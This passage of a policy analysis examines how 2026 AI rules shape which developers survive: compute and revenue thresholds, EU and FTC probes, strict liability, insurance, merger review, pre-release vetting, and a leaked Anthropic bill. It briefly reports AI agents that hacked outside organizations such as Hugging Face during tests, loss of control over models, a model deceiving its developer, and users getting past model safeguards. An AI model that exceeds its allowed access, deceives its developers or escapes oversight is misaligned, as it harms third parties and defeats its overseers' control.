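Mistral had about $400 million in revenue by the last public estimate, which would put it below California's revenue threshold. It would still owe the full European duties on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a closer measure of possible danger than revenue, which reflects a developer's ability to pay. A revenue threshold makes less sense for safety if developers with little revenue can train models close to the frontier.

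California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates too, so a takeover can bring a small developer under the stricter rules. Licensing-and-hiring deals can have a similar effect, because the researchers move to a company that is already above the revenue threshold.

Compute thresholds also exempt increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, then about two years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with 10²⁵ and stay under the California threshold that applied to the earlier model.

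The Californian law penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to make vague promises. Its list of reportable incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A hack that only exposed data would usually have to meet another criterion, for example that the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

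### Investigations in Brussels and Washington

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks, and could open them in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. So far it has only sent requests for information. It wants to know, among other things, whether the agents involved reached any organization based in the EU.

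Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the hacks, because it exempts research and the hacks happened during tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the hacks might still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption covers them, the law will not apply to the most serious accidents so far, and developers will have a legal reason to do dangerous work before release.

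The maximum fine, 3 percent of annual sales, depends heavily on when the Commission decides, assuming it uses sales from the previous financial year. Anthropic's run rate was around $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the maximum based on that year's sales would be less than $280 million. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a decision in 2027 could cost it well over $500 million. Neither fine would threaten its survival, and losing access to European customers would hurt it far more.

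The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

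The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if it breaks a promise that mattered to them, so a developer that publishes detailed safety claims takes a legal risk that a more secretive one avoids. This rewards honesty, but a developer can also reduce its risk by promising less, as several did in 2025 and 2026.

Both inquiries also concern companies that disclosed their own incidents. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Anthropic found some of its later incidents by searching old records of its agents' activity. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. The White House responded in October by ordering frontier developers to report known incidents immediately, but a company can obey that order without looking for unknown ones. To encourage companies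 to search, authorities would have to punish concealment and neglect more heavily than the incidents themselves.

### Strict liability

Ordinary negligence law requires victims to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Kahn compares strict liability to the law on dangerous animals in many places, which makes a tiger's owner pay if the tiger hurts someone.

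Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* that American courts could treat advanced AI like blasting with explosives and other activities that remain dangerous even when people take care. OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that its agent had hacked Hugging Face. A victim would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a company when the company itself did not know. But courts usually reserve this category for uncommon activities, and AI is now in everyday use, so Porcaro's argument is stronger for experiments with autonomous hacking agents than for a chatbot.

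Under strict liability, harm to outsiders would affect which developers survive, but only up to the value of each developer's assets. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that careless developers have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year and careful ones have a 0.5 percent chance. The table shows the most a developer would gain each year by being careful if it had to pay for damage up to the full value of its assets.

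| Developer's assets | Accident causing $1 billion of harm | Accident causing $20 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $15 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion | $15 million | $15 million |
| $50 million | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |

If an accident happens, the smallest developer's owners lose $50 million and the victims bear the rest. The developer therefore has no more reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one, and it can spend less on care than its rivals and charge lower prices. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

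Companies seem to respond to liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American companies by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Strict liability could therefore lead large AI developers to put their riskiest experiments into separate companies with few assets, unless courts held the parent companies liable.

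Compulsory insurance would prevent much of this escape from liability. Owners of large American nuclear reactors must carry insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. To cover the $1 billion accident, an insurer that knew the odds would charge a careful developer at least $5 million a year and a careless one at least $20 million. For a developer with $50 million in annual revenue, these premiums would be 10 and 40 percent of revenue. Careless small developers would probably leave the market first, but careful ones would also bear a cost that would be negligible for Anthropic.

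However, no insurer knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a company that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each member would lose money from the others' mistakes, so it would have a reason to inspect the others. The weakness is that there are few frontier developers and they use similar methods. A flaw they all shared could bring claims against every member at once, and the company might not have enough money to pay them.

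Strict liability would threaten open-weight developers the most. They can't recall a model that people have downloaded, watch how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards, and they earn nothing from most users. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The move into customers' markets is plausible because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to provide the finished service itself. American courts would find it hard to collect damages from Chinese developers, so strict liability might remove American open-weight models while leaving Chinese ones available.

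The EU has chosen a narrower form of strict liability. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. Victims must show that a product was defective, but they need not show that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

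Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but disputes the claim, made by some opponents of regulation, that it can replace regulation. The table gives one reason to agree. When the possible harm exceeds everything a developer owns, increasing its liability has no further effect on its behaviour, so a regulator would have to act before the accident.

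### Review of takeovers and licensing-and-hiring deals

Merger control limits takeovers, which are one way developers leave the population. Authorities can block a takeover or attach conditions, but a deal to license a developer's technology and hire its staff may not legally be a takeover. American companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't trigger that duty, though the authorities can still investigate afterwards.

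Competition authorities reached different conclusions about whether they could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that it could, because a team and its know-how could amount to a business. It allowed the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but had no power over it, because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped the case after the EU's highest court limited its power to take referrals from national authorities.

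American authorities reportedly asked questions about all three of the 2024 deals. No authority blocked any of them.

The usual merger tests are poorly suited to small developers. Under US guidelines, a merger in a highly concentrated market is presumed harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points. The rise is twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. Based on the revenue figures given earlier for the five dedicated developers, Anthropic would add about 46 points by buying Mistral (2 × 61.2 × 0.38) and more than 4,600 by buying OpenAI. An authority could therefore approve a series of small deals, each fairly harmless to present customers, that together leave far fewer organizations able to train a frontier model. It can object that a small company might have become an important rival, but that is harder to prove.

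A supplier can also influence a developer by investing in it, without buying it. The CMA looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and concluded that none of them qualified for a full merger review. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

Merger authorities treat safety mainly as part of product quality. If two developers compete to offer safer models, an authority can treat the loss of that competition as a harm to customers. It is much less clear whether an American authority could approve an otherwise illegal merger because it would slow a race or protect the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

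A broader test has precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must approve any transfer of a reactor's operating licence, and it checks whether the new owner has the money and technical skill to run the reactor safely. A similar rule for AI could have required Google to keep DeepMind's ethics board, or SpaceX to maintain a safety team at xAI. Such a rule would favour buyers with good safety records, whereas ordinary merger control mostly favours buyers that don't compete with the target.

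Wheeler's warning about dominant firms absorbing their rivals applies especially in a bust. American merger authorities may allow a takeover they would otherwise oppose if the target is about to fail and has no better buyer. In a general shortage of capital, the only buyers with cash could be the largest companies.

### Vetting models before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. It directs three government agencies to set a classified test of hacking ability that determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order forbids compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had compared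 the plan to the agency that approves medicines.

Developers have reason to doubt that they can safely refuse. That same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models after a report that users had got past their safeguards. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system "de facto" licensing. A start-up with a single product might have found such an interruption harder to survive than Anthropic did.

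The case for vetting is that a government with classified knowledge can test whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, which customers can't judge. If every leading developer takes part, none loses customers to a rival that skipped the test.

The case against the AI review framework is that newcomers can't prepare for a review whose terms only their competitors have seen. The White House completed the framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October. It had shown the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations asked for its release, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

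The direct burden of the White House's AI vetting plan would fall on the leading developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. If the best open-weight model is three months behind, a 30-day wait would use up a third of the leaders' advantage. The exemption would help small developers survive, but it would also leave unvetted the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

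The history of drug approval partly supports the fear that vetting would favor incumbents. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that stricter American rules had sharply reduced research productivity at small drug companies, while large ones gained sales from weaker competition. The comparison is inexact because drug companies must run long, costly trials, whereas the government does much of the work in a 30-day examination. Vetting would resemble drug approval more closely if developers had to pay for their own large safety trials.

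### The proposed standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a permanent body to test frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He based the proposal on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). According to 葉 (2026), in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*, the industry would probably pay for the body, and its members would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

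Such a body could raise the minimum by giving a small developer access to tests it couldn't afford to design. It could also protect incumbents. 葉 reports one executive's argument that members' views tend to dominate the groups that write such standards, so the standards would reflect the interests of the companies they regulate. The executive still preferred getting imperfect standards soon to waiting for perfect ones. Much depends on how the body charges its members, because a flat fee would repeat the problem of fixed compliance costs, while a fee proportional to revenue would avoid it.

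Another executive thought the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was a better precedent than FINRA. American nuclear companies founded it after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to take it seriously, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. AI developers have less to fear so far, since the July hacks did not interrupt their sales.

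The six companies that signed the White House accord each agreed to hire an outside auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign. The signatories, which include the chip maker Nvidia, can all easily afford an auditor, so the accord adds almost nothing to their risk of failure.

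Standards can also affect the companies that build on frontier models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer that supplies two competing firms. In the model, policies that made the firms compete harder on quality raised the developer's profits and reduced the two firms' profits. This suggests that developers could profit from rules aimed at their customers, but with only one developer, the model can't show which developers would survive.

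### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

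A single national law would save every developer the cost of following several state laws, and the saving would matter most to small ones. But if the national law were weaker, careful developers would lose some of their protection from careless competitors. Because evaluators don't need a licence, new ones could enter the field easily and bring new methods, but a developer could also choose a lenient one.

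The court test is probably the provision that most affects which developers survive. A developer with a large legal team could contest the government's evidence for months, while a small one might give in at once. It is also very hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when no one has seen the danger before. Anthropic's reply, as reported, addressed the wording on state laws but not this part of the criticism.
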